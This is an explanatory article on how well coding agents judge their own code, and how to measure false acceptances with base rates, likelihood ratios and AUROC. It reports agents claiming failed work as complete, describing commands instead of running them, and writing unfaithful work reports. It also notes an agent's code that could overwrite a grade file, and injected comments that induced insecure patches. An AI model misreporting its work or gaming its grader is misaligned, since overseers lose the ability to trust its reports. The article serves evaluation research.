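# Whether a language model can certify that its own code ran successfully and faithfully

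## How the generate-execute-reflect loop works and what it is asked to certify

A coding agent is a language model with access to software that lets it write files, run programs and read their output. Many coding and research agents work in a generate-execute-reflect loop. The model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the same model reads the output and either declares the work done or changes the program and tries again. In the reflection step, the model judges its own code, logs and outputs. If no human looks at the work before the system passes it on, every later step that uses the work depends on that judgment.

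Take a small invented experiment. People misspell the questions they type into a search engine, and a researcher wants to know whether a spelling corrector would help the engine find the right document. The plan has two arms, each with 200 questions drawn at random from a large collection. In one arm the program searches with the questions as people typed them. In the other it corrects each question first. An agent writes the program, runs it and reads this log:

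```
corrector loaded
200 questions corrected
accuracy without corrector: 0.61
accuracy with corrector: 0.64
exit code 0
```

Nothing here looks wrong. The exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 conventionally means that it signalled no error. The scores are believable, and a small improvement is about what one would expect from a spelling corrector. The agent marks the experiment complete. But the second arm of the program contains these two lines:

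```
fixed = correct(question)
results = search(question)
```

The program corrects the question but then discards the correction and searches with the original, so the corrector has no effect on anything the program measures. The scores differ only because each arm drew its own sample. With 200 questions per arm, chance alone typically moves the gap between two such scores by about five percentage points, so a gap of three points is noise.

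Real agents make this mistake too. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent built a graph of its surroundings and then picked its actions at random, without using the graph. Newer models still approve bad work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on long chains of software engineering steps and graded each step separately. Judging by a sample of their final reports, the agents reported 52% of the failed steps as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement.

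### The loop in CodeScientist

CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good system to walk through because its makers published the prompts. It is a semi-automatic research system, which ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old by now. It generates ideas for experiments from research papers, a human picks the promising ones and adds short comments, and the system then plans, builds, runs and writes up each experiment. The loop sits in the experiment builder, which Jansen and colleagues summarise as

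$$g, r, l = \text{Builder}(p, c)$$

where $p$ is the plan and $c$ a set of code examples, and the builder returns the finished code $g$, the results $r$ and the logs $l$. The code examples, or "codeblocks", are vetted snippets for jobs that come up again and again, such as calling a language model or comparing two systems statistically. The instructions tell the model to copy from them as much as it can.

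From the plan and the examples, the model writes a first version of the program in Python. The finished programs averaged 506 lines.

The builder then runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The sandbox saves the log file, the results file, and the program's output and error streams. Calls to outside language models go through a proxy, which counts them and enforces a spending limit. All this software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

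In the next step, reflection, the model receives the plan, the code examples, a list of earlier changes, its current program and everything the sandbox recorded, including installation errors, container errors and the record of language-model calls. It must determine whether the experiment completed "successfully and faithfully" and give its verdict as two true-or-false flags. `is_ok_stage` should be true if the model is confident that the code does what the instructions asked and that the run went fine. `is_ok` should be true only when the last stage the plan called for has finished. The flags concern whether the program implements the experiment correctly, so poor scores are no reason to withhold approval. The same reply must also contain a complete program, so one call to the model produces both the verdict and the repair.

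In the reflection prompt, Jansen and colleagues warn the model that when it is unsure how to implement something, it often "simulates" it with a fake benchmark, model call or algorithm. They also tell it not to invent errors, and not to report perceived errors in the code that cause no faulty behaviour. That last instruction is sensible, since the loop might otherwise never end, but it could also make the model less likely to catch a problem like the one in the spelling program, whose output shows no symptoms.

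At the reflection step, the prompt contains both the code, which calls `search(question)`, and a plan that specifies something else, so the model has everything it needs to notice the mismatch. If it approves the program anyway, it has failed to read closely, and giving it access to more files would not fix that.

To save money, the builder starts small, using a switch in the program with three settings. For a question-answering task, the smallest might cover 10 questions and run in a few minutes, to catch bugs. The pilot might cover a few hundred and ideally takes less than an hour or two, to see whether the results look promising. The full experiment uses all the data. When the model approves one stage, it names the next, and if it finds large errors it can return to the smallest setting. The paper is inconsistent about how the full experiment starts. In the main text, the builder moves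 to it automatically after a successful pilot, but under the planning prompt in the appendix, the builder stops after the pilot so that a human can check the results and start the full run. At least one of the reports in the appendix comes from a pilot, which used 50 episodes of a text game instead of the 200 planned for the full experiment.

Pilot runs take little compute and can find crashes, badly formatted replies and missing packages. They don't reveal the fault in the spelling program, which fails to use its corrector on 10 questions just as it does on 10,000.

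The cycle of running and revising continues until the model approves the experiment or a hard limit on time, cost or debug iterations is reached. If the model approves, the experiment goes to a reporting step, where a model writes a short paper and a summary from the plan, code, results and logs. The reporting prompt begins with a statement that the model wrote the code, ran it and "decided that the code and execution were likely OK". For the summary, the model must again judge whether the experiment was faithful, using the labels "faithful", "deviations" and "errors", but by then the earlier approval is part of the background it starts from.

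### Where the design comes from

The idea of an agent that criticises its own attempts and retries goes back at least to 2023, when *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues) divided the work among three components, each built on a language model or, in some tasks, on simpler rules. The Actor attempts the task, and the Evaluator scores the attempt. The Self-Reflection model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short note on what went wrong. This note goes into a memory that the Actor reads before its next try. The loop runs until the Evaluator scores an attempt as correct.

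The Evaluator decides when to stop, and Shinn and colleagues used very different ones for different tasks. For question answering, it compared the agent's answer with the known right answer, which is an oracle, a source of correct answers independent of the model being checked. For programming, the loop had no oracle. The model wrote its own tests, the system discarded any that were not valid code and kept at most six, and a program that passed them all counted as finished. A wrong program can pass weak tests, and Shinn and colleagues note that the agent then submits it too early.

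In the same year Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, built a loop of three steps: generate code, explain it, and produce feedback on whether it is correct. It ends when the feedback is positive or the turns run out. Their three test settings show how much the job of the reflection step depends on what else is available:

- When translating programs from C++ to Python, the loop had ten tests per problem and stopped when the code passed them all. The model had no verdict to give.
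- When writing short Python functions, the model saw one test out of three. Passing it was not enough, and the model still had to infer whether the code was right.
- When writing database queries there were no tests, and the verdict was entirely the model's own.

In one database example, the question was which customers had both an "On Road" order and a "Shipped" order. The model's first query selected customers with either. It ran without error and returned a plausible answer, the name George. During reflection, the model caught the mistake by explaining the query in words and comparing the explanation with the question. Its next query returned an empty table, and the one after that was right.

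Automated research systems then adopted the loop. In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that crashed or timed out went back to a coding assistant, which could try again up to four times. After each completed experiment, the assistant took notes on the results and planned the next one. CodeScientist includes an explicit question about faithfulness at that point. It also merges two of Reflexion's roles by using a single call to score the attempt and work out what to change.

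### Five claims inside one "done"

When an agent marks an experiment complete, it may be claiming that the code ran, that it finished, that its output is correct, that the code implements the plan, and that the report matches the run. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A log is good evidence for the first two claims but much weaker evidence for the rest.

The spelling program did run, but a model may not run its code at all. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of trying to get coding work out of small open-weight models, mentions sessions in which the model described a shell command instead of invoking it. The model's statement that it ran the program is therefore not enough. The evidence has to come from the harness, and a command and exit code recorded by the sandbox itself are sufficient.

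An exit code of 0 is some evidence that a run completed, but it can mislead because programs often catch their own errors. One program that CodeScientist wrote asks a language model for predictions, and when it cannot parse a reply, it writes an error line to the log and carries on. This is a reasonable way to keep one bad reply from ending a long run, but such a program could lose a large part of its data and still finish with exit code 0. A results file doesn't prove completion either, because when the CodeScientist container hits its time limit, the system still returns whatever files exist, as of their last save. Better proof is a count of items processed and skipped, alongside the number planned, which a log can easily include. The spelling program's log has a count of corrections but not of searches, though the exit code of 0 and two final scores make it fairly likely that the run completed.

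Execution success means that code ran to the end without crashing, and this is all an exit code can show. Sometimes, though, the correct behaviour is to crash. One task in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues is to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua, and the hidden tests include programs that must stop with an error. Without those tests, an interpreter that ignored every failed assertion could pass by running every program to completion.

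To know whether the output is correct, you need an oracle, such as hidden tests or a reference implementation. A log can contain an oracle's results if someone ran one, but those results are only as good as the oracle's coverage. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but still got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only 2 of the public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

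The problem is worse for research code. Researchers usually run experiments to find results they don't already know, so an oracle for the final number rarely exists, though there can still be one for parts of the program. The researcher could look up the right documents for ten questions by hand and check that the program scores those ten correctly. The spelling program would pass this check, because the search engine did put the right document first for 128 of the 200 questions in the second arm, and the resulting score of 0.64 correctly measures search without a spelling corrector.

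Whether the code implements the plan therefore needs its own check. One way is to trace the code from the component under test to the number it is supposed to influence. Another is to replace the corrector with one that returns gibberish and run the program again on the same questions. If the score is still 0.64, the program does not use the corrector. The ordinary log cannot replace either check, because it contains only what the program was written to print. The line "200 questions corrected" is true, but it does not show that the program sent the corrected questions to the search engine. The log would have exposed the fault if the program had printed the exact text it sent, but a model that wrote code to print that text would probably have sent the right text in the first place.

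Jansen and colleagues found that even an expert has trouble spotting such faults, because much of what the model describes is usually there in part, and the faulty code may be a line or two in a long program. The same problem occurs in ordinary software work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every failed run and found that in 75.3% of them the agent had either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a helper, stub or proxy instead. For example, an internal merge routine can pass its test while the live service still uses the old behaviour. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which tested a coding agent on business software, calls the general fault "code-level success mistaken for task-level success". In one case, company policy allowed only consecutive days off, but the agent ignored the rule when it made the schedule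 and then claimed success.

The last item to certify is the report. Its numbers should have provenance, meaning that each can be traced to the run that produced it, and a log is often enough to check that. For agents that act on the outside world, the evidence is outside the log. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says it made the booking.

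Suppose the agent in the spelling experiment writes, "Spelling correction raised accuracy from 61% to 64%." Both figures match the log, but the word "raised" is false, and nothing in the log shows that. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a closely similar case from real software. An agent reported that its function for resuming a session filtered out certain other sessions before showing the results. The agent had written a lookup and a filtering loop, and the recorded tests passed. But the code could find a result without ever obtaining the list it needed for filtering.

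A report can also disclose that a run departed from the plan. The plan for one CodeScientist experiment called for bootstrap resampling, a standard way to estimate how uncertain a result is. The reflection step approved the run even though, according to the finished report, the resampling was "not fully implemented".

Asking the agent to check again does not necessarily separate these claims. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer told an agent to re-verify its work item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code and done "executable verification", and that 10 out of 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the column for it did not exist.

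## How to measure a model's check of its own code

One session like that proves that a false approval can happen, but not how often. To find the rate, someone has to run the agent on many tasks, establish which runs were right without asking the agent, and compare that with the agent's own verdicts. Each run then lands in one of four cells:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Work is right | correct acceptance | false rejection |
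| Work is wrong | false acceptance | correct rejection |

A check can avoid one kind of error completely and still be useless. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that check other agents' work, includes a program that rejected all ten wrong solutions, so it had no false acceptances. But it also rejected all four right ones, because they edited a source file that the task allowed them to edit and the check did not. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved the task in only 44%. If submitting work counts as approving it, this model had the opposite problem, since it approved every solution, right or wrong.

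### Two rates that both get called "false positives"

People use "false positive rate" loosely to mean the count of false acceptances divided by either of two different totals.

The false acceptance rate is the fraction of wrong runs that the check accepts. The error share among accepted runs is the fraction of accepted runs that are wrong. Anyone who has to rely on accepted work needs to know the error share.

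Suppose a check accepts 95% of right runs and 40% of wrong ones. Here is what happens when 100 runs go through it, first on tasks where the agent usually succeeds and then on tasks where it usually fails:

| | 60 of 100 runs right | 20 of 100 runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Right runs accepted | 57 | 19 |
| Wrong runs accepted | 16 | 32 |
| All accepted runs | 73 | 51 |
| Error share among accepted runs | 16/73 = 22% | 32/51 = 63% |

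The false acceptance rate is 40% in both columns, yet the error share nearly triples. Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If $p$ is the share of runs that are right, $t$ the share of right runs accepted and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + t\,p}$$

The base rate $p$, the share of runs that are right, depends on the agent and the tasks rather than on the check. So a team could test a check on easy tasks, find that almost four in five approvals are correct, and then move the agent to harder tasks where most approvals are wrong.

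The example is also optimistic, because it keeps $t$ and $f$ fixed as the tasks get harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 models judge solutions to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. On harder problems the models recognised a smaller share of the correct solutions, often because they compared them with a wrong answer they had worked out themselves. Their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. If code behaves the same way, harder tasks lower both the base rate and the quality of the check.

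### How much an approval should change your mind

To separate the check from the base rate, divide the share of right runs accepted by the share of wrong runs accepted. This is the likelihood ratio of an approval, which Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, writes as $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{t}{f} = \frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 2.4, \qquad \text{odds after approval} = \Lambda \times \text{odds before}$$

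With 60 right runs and 40 wrong ones, the odds that a run is right are 1.5 to 1. The check approves 57 of the right runs and 16 of the wrong ones, so an approval multiplies the odds by about 2.4, to about 3.6 to 1. A factor of 1 would mean that approval carries no information. For only 5% of approved runs to be wrong with the same mix of runs, the factor would have to be about 12.7, so a check that approves 95% of right runs could approve at most 7.5% of wrong ones.

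Real agents fall far short of that. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and, as already mentioned, 52% of the steps they failed, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. When an agent made such a report, the step had in fact failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so the report is only slightly informative.

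Most of the gap between models in how often their clean reports are wrong comes from how well they write code, and a smaller part from how well they judge it. Claude Opus 5.5's clean reports were wrong 26% of the time and Grok 4.7's 82%, but Opus also failed only 43% of its steps, while Grok failed 86%. These figures imply likelihood ratios, which measure how informative a clean report is, of about 2.1 for Opus and 1.4 for Grok. If Grok had passed as many steps as Opus, with its reports no more informative, only about 35% of its clean reports would have been wrong.

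*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the base-rate effect even more clearly. Ten coding agents each extended software features over several stages, building on their own earlier code without ever learning the results of the hidden tests. When an agent's own tests passed on the current stage, its work was still wrong 28.7% of the time if it had passed the previous stage and 75.5% of the time if it had failed the previous stage. This gap is not evidence that the agents' tests had become much worse, because the failure rates were 29.8% and 77.4% when those tests were ignored. Taking the agents' tests into account changed the estimate by only one or two percentage points in each case.

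Across all stages, the published percentages imply that the agents' own tests passed in about 77% of correct stages and 70% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, called verifier gain. It is the share of correct answers among those the verifier accepts minus the share among all answers. Gain is easy to read, but it doesn't show how often approvals are wrong. In the worked example, it is 18 percentage points on the easy tasks and 17 on the hard ones, even though most approvals on the hard tasks are wrong.

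The same arithmetic affects anyone who reports the share of runs approved as if it were the success rate. In the worked example that share is 73% when 60% of runs are right, and 51% when only 20% are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a classical correction, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{share approved} - f}{t - f}$$

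For the hard tasks this gives (0.51 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.20, the true success rate. The correction requires first measuring $t$ and $f$ on work whose correctness is known, and when the two are close, small errors can change the estimate a lot. With the rates implied by FeatureArc, the denominator is about 0.07, so an error of two percentage points in the share approved would shift the estimated success rate by almost 30 points.

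### When the check gives a score

Some checks return a number, such as "90% likely to be correct", instead of a verdict. The false acceptance rate then depends on where someone sets the cut-off. A common way around this is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a right item, picked at random, gets a higher score than a wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the formula from *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), with $s^+$ and $s^-$ standing here for the two scores:

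$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The yes-or-no check from the example ranks a right run above a wrong one when it accepts the first and rejects the second, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. It gives both runs the same verdict with probability 0.41, and these ties count as half. Its AUROC is therefore 0.57 + 0.205, or about 0.78, on both the easy and the hard tasks. Like the likelihood ratio, the AUROC can't be used to estimate the error share without a base rate.

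In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models each reviewed their own finished patches, of which 22% to 35% were correct. The AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.58. With only 100 tasks, values that low are hard to distinguish from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A check that gave every right patch 99% and every wrong patch 98% would get a perfect 1, but a reader who took the 98% at face value would accept every wrong patch.

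A good AUROC may also come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which is of little use to an agent deciding whether a particular attempt is finished. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore separates a pooled AUROC, which compares any successful attempt with any failed one, from a within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task. In Hathidara's tests on text games and a simulated shop, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the model's output reached pooled AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, while the confidence scores that Hathidara had trained the model to give reached 0.68 to 0.85.

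### Reading Reflexion's table

*Reflexion*, where the model wrote its own tests, is a good place to practise, because its "false positive" figures are easy to misread. Shinn and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They give a false positive figure of 16.3% for MBPP in Python and 1.4% for HumanEval in Python. Here is their table with the columns renamed:

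| | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy with Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the model's tests | Right, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The 16.3% is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Shinn and colleagues define it as the probability that a submission is wrong given that the tests pass, and their table fits this definition, since the "true positive" and "false positive" columns add up to 1 in every row. If it were the false acceptance rate, "false positive" and "true negative" would add up to 1, but on MBPP in Python they add up to 0.57.

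The false acceptance rate is much higher. The table does not give the share of programs that passed the model's tests, but the accuracy figures determine it if the table's columns describe the final submissions. Accuracy was 84% among MBPP programs that passed and 59% among those that failed, so for overall accuracy to be 77%, a little under three quarters must have passed. About half of all the wrong MBPP programs therefore passed the model's own tests. The same calculation for HumanEval in Python gives about one in seven. Single attempts were right about 80% of the time on both benchmarks, so the base rate can't explain this gap, and the tests were worse on MBPP.

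The method raised accuracy on MBPP by about four points in Rust but lowered it by three in Python. False positives, which Shinn and colleagues blame for the drop in Python, can't fully explain it. When the loop accepts a wrong first attempt, the result is the same as it would have been without the loop. Leaving aside luck in sampling, the loop can do worse than a single attempt only by rejecting correct programs and then breaking them. This is plausible, because the last column shows that 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed the model's tests were correct. False rejections therefore matter too when a rejection triggers a rewrite.

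### What a sound measurement needs

All these rates depend on knowing which runs were right, so the agent must not have access to the tests or grades that determine this. Wang and colleagues withheld the hidden tests and their results from the agent. Zeng and colleagues went further and attacked their own graders before using them. In an early version of one task, the agent's code could leave a background process running that overwrote the grade file and made the step pass.

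The check and the oracle also have to be different tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed HumanEval's standard tests, then judged them with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, as expected from the base rate. If they had used the standard tests both times, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and the measured error share would have been zero.

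Even a hidden oracle misses some errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular coding benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode's judge. It found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems. An error share measured with a weak oracle is therefore likely to be too low, particularly on hard tasks.

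The rates that can be calculated depend on how the runs were chosen. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges four right and four wrong solutions per problem where they could. That is a good way to measure $t$ and $f$, but an error share calculated from such a sample assumes that half of all work is right. For the check in the worked example it would be 30%, which is correct for neither set of tasks. Accepted runs alone, which may be all that a user ever sees, can give the error share but not the false acceptance rate, because the rejected runs are missing. The safest course is to keep every run.

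Some runs crash or hit a hard limit before giving a verdict, and these should be reported separately. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 19% of failed steps ended without a final report. Agents falsely reported completion in 52% of failed steps if these count as rejections, and in 64% if they are excluded. Either choice is acceptable, but readers can't compare two systems without knowing which was used for each.

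Finally, the model should be tested on its own work, not on bugs planted in good code or failures borrowed from another model, though both are easy to collect. Han argues that false acceptances have to be measured on the errors the generating model really makes, because a check can be excellent on random errors and still miss those. Models also tend to overlook mistakes in their own work that they would catch in someone else's. The source of the errors can change the result greatly. When Zhou and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B judge maths solutions, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

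## Asking the model to judge code it has just written

In the least demanding form of reflection, the model rereads its program and whatever the run printed, then gives a verdict without adding a new test. This rereading includes the faulty line in the spelling program, but whether a model catches such a line depends on how subtle the fault is and where the code appears in the conversation.

### Self-attribution bias

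In a conversation with a model, a patch (a set of changes to existing code) can appear in the user's turn as material to review, or in the model's own turn as something it has just produced. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this placement changes the model's judgment of the patch.

They used ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In the part on correctness, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and rated them from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests determined which patches were right. Khullar and colleagues picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. The rater could meet a patch in three ways:

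- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins, and the user presents the patch for rating.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same turn. The chance of misranking a right and a wrong patch thus rose from about 1% in a fresh context to 11% in the same turn. (The caption of the plot identifies GPT-5 as the rater. One sentence in the paper's text seems to attribute the two lower figures to Claude Sonnet 4.)

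The drop comes mainly from the wrong patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the right ones. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a rating that is already 9 out of 10 cannot rise much further. Whatever the cause, a loop that stops when the rating is high enough will let more wrong patches through, because their ratings have risen.

Khullar and colleagues found the same bias in judgments of security. They hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, then asked models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

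The model's lenient ratings of its own code don't seem to come from knowing who wrote it, since stating the authorship had little effect. When the patch came in a fresh context, prompts that attributed it to the rater, to another model or to nobody typically gave average risk ratings within half a point of each other. The rating changes when the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn. The weak effect of stated authorship may be particular to code, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that explicit labels do shift scores when models judge stories and research proposals.

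Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it judged insecure patches, and the bias did not consistently decline as the amount increased. They tested this on only one model and one task, but the result gives no reason to expect that more reasoning will fix the problem.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. Suppose a developer inserts another model's patches into the conversation as if the rater had written them, then checks the ratings against known results. Claude Sonnet 4 got an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format, so the format looks harmless. The developer picks a cut-off that blocks nearly all the wrong patches and deploys the check. The model now rates its own patches, and it rates them too high, so the cut-off is too low.

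Claude's 0.99 and GPT-5's 0.89 differ in both rater and authorship, so comparing them can't by itself show that authorship caused the gap. Better evidence comes from a grid in which the models rated their own and one another's patches. The inflation was concentrated where a model rated its own patches, though it did not appear for every model in every setting. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, and nobody has measured how large the bias is after hours of agent work.

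### Self-preference is a different problem

A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same piece of work differently depending on how the conversation presents it. Self-preference means that a model favours its own output over other models' output. The two are easy to confuse, but self-preference can be reasonable, because a strong model's answers may be better than the others.

When a model rates its own code above another model's, the reason may be better code rather than self-preference. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro estimate the chance that each model's patches for 25 tasks were correct. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. On the full set of 100 tasks, GPT solved 35% and Gemini 22%, so both models' ratings may simply reflect which patches were better.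 Both models also greatly overestimated how likely the patches were to be correct, whichever model wrote them.

There is some evidence that models really do prefer their own code. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 indicate a preference, and found 1.88 on LiveCodeBench for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. The preference was stronger for longer outputs. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will sometimes pick its own by mistake, and a careless analyst would count this as bias. After correcting for this, half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

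In a simple generate-execute-reflect loop, the model judges only one program, so self-preference has little effect. It matters more when an agent ranks its own attempts against those of other models.

### Reading wrong code as right

A fresh context removes one source of error, but the model still has to understand the code. Early studies show that models could be very bad at this.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, had ChatGPT write programs and then asked whether each was correct. Most of the work used GPT-3.5, with a smaller check on GPT-4. They also tried leading questions, asking whether the model agreed that the code was wrong, or that it was right. These are the results for the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, with the likelihood ratio of an approval worked out from their counts:

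| | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, neutral question | 42 of 48 | 116 of 116 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, "the code is right" | 46 of 48 | 116 of 116 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, "the code is wrong" | 28 of 48 | 85 of 116 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, neutral question | 27 of 36 | 123 of 128 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, "the code is wrong" | 13 of 36 | 109 of 128 | 2.4 |

GPT-3.5 changed some of its verdicts depending on how the question was worded, but it still approved most programs when told that they were wrong. Being told this helped it catch 14 more bad programs than the neutral question did, but also led it to reject 31 good ones. Even its correct rejections were often lucky, since it explained what was wrong with 17 of the 20 bad programs it caught this way, and only 9 of those explanations were right. GPT-4 did much better with the same question.

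Yu and colleagues report that ChatGPT wrongly approved its code in 39% of cases on average. This figure is misleadingly low because it is a share of all programs, including the correct ones. About 43% of the programs were wrong, so GPT-3.5 approved roughly nine out of ten wrong programs.

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models to tell correct programs from "counterfeits", wrong programs good enough to pass some weak check. The two kinds were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 and two open models, CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, classified about 60% correctly and were biased towards calling programs correct. GPT-4 classified about 80% correctly, without that bias.

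One counterfeit was supposed to check that every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. It only compared the number of each, so it would accept `><`. GPT-3.5 judged it correct, reasoning that equal counts meant matching brackets, although it interpreted the requirement correctly when asked to write the function.

Gu and colleagues then removed the problem descriptions and asked the models what each program would output for a given input. On inputs where a counterfeit failed, the models often predicted a correct program's output. Apparently they recognised what the code was meant to do and gave that result instead of the actual one. This is a serious weakness for a reflection step, which has to notice when code doesn't do what it was meant to do.

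The models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, likewise found no self-preference when four older open models judged C programs without being told who wrote them, but the judgments were poor. Gemma 7B approved nearly everything, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models rejected nearly everything. The larger one judged its own programs with 65% accuracy, but it would have matched that by approving all of them, since 65% were correct.

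### What newer models change

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' late 2025 study are far better at programming than GPT-4, but they could hardly tell their correct patches from their incorrect ones. The reviewing model worked in a fresh context and could read the whole repository, but could not run code. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

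Reading the patch did not appear to improve the models' predictions. Before any patch existed, with only the task and the repository, they reached AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, compared with 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after reading the patch, though the differences are within the noise. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

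These results are hard to reconcile with the fresh-context AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' study. The tasks are one likely reason. Kaddour and colleagues used SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across four files, and wrong patches there may look much more like correct ones. If so, the difficulty of the code matters far more than the format of the conversation, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.10. The 0.99 is not a reliable estimate of what a fresh review usually achieves.

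Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs helps somewhat. For a fix to a library website, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and estimated 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed patches that got a confident approval (an estimate of at least 70%) fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates equally for good and bad patches, so the estimates were no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad patches, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

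One possible reason for the optimism is that coding mistakes tend to raise errors, while other mistakes can go unnoticed. The business-software agent in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. A bad import or a misspelled field name raised an exception, but violating a company policy gave no sign of a problem until the benchmark's checker ran. The paper suggests that training on coding tasks teaches models to equate running without errors with success.

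### Training a model to simulate its own code

To judge a program by reading it, a model has to work out what the program will do. GPT-3.5 was bad at this. When Yu and colleagues asked it for a test report, it wrote one without running any tests. For a correct function that sums the cubes of the first few even numbers, it wrote 216 as the expected answer, calculated the sum as 288 on the same line, and then marked the function as failing for returning 288.

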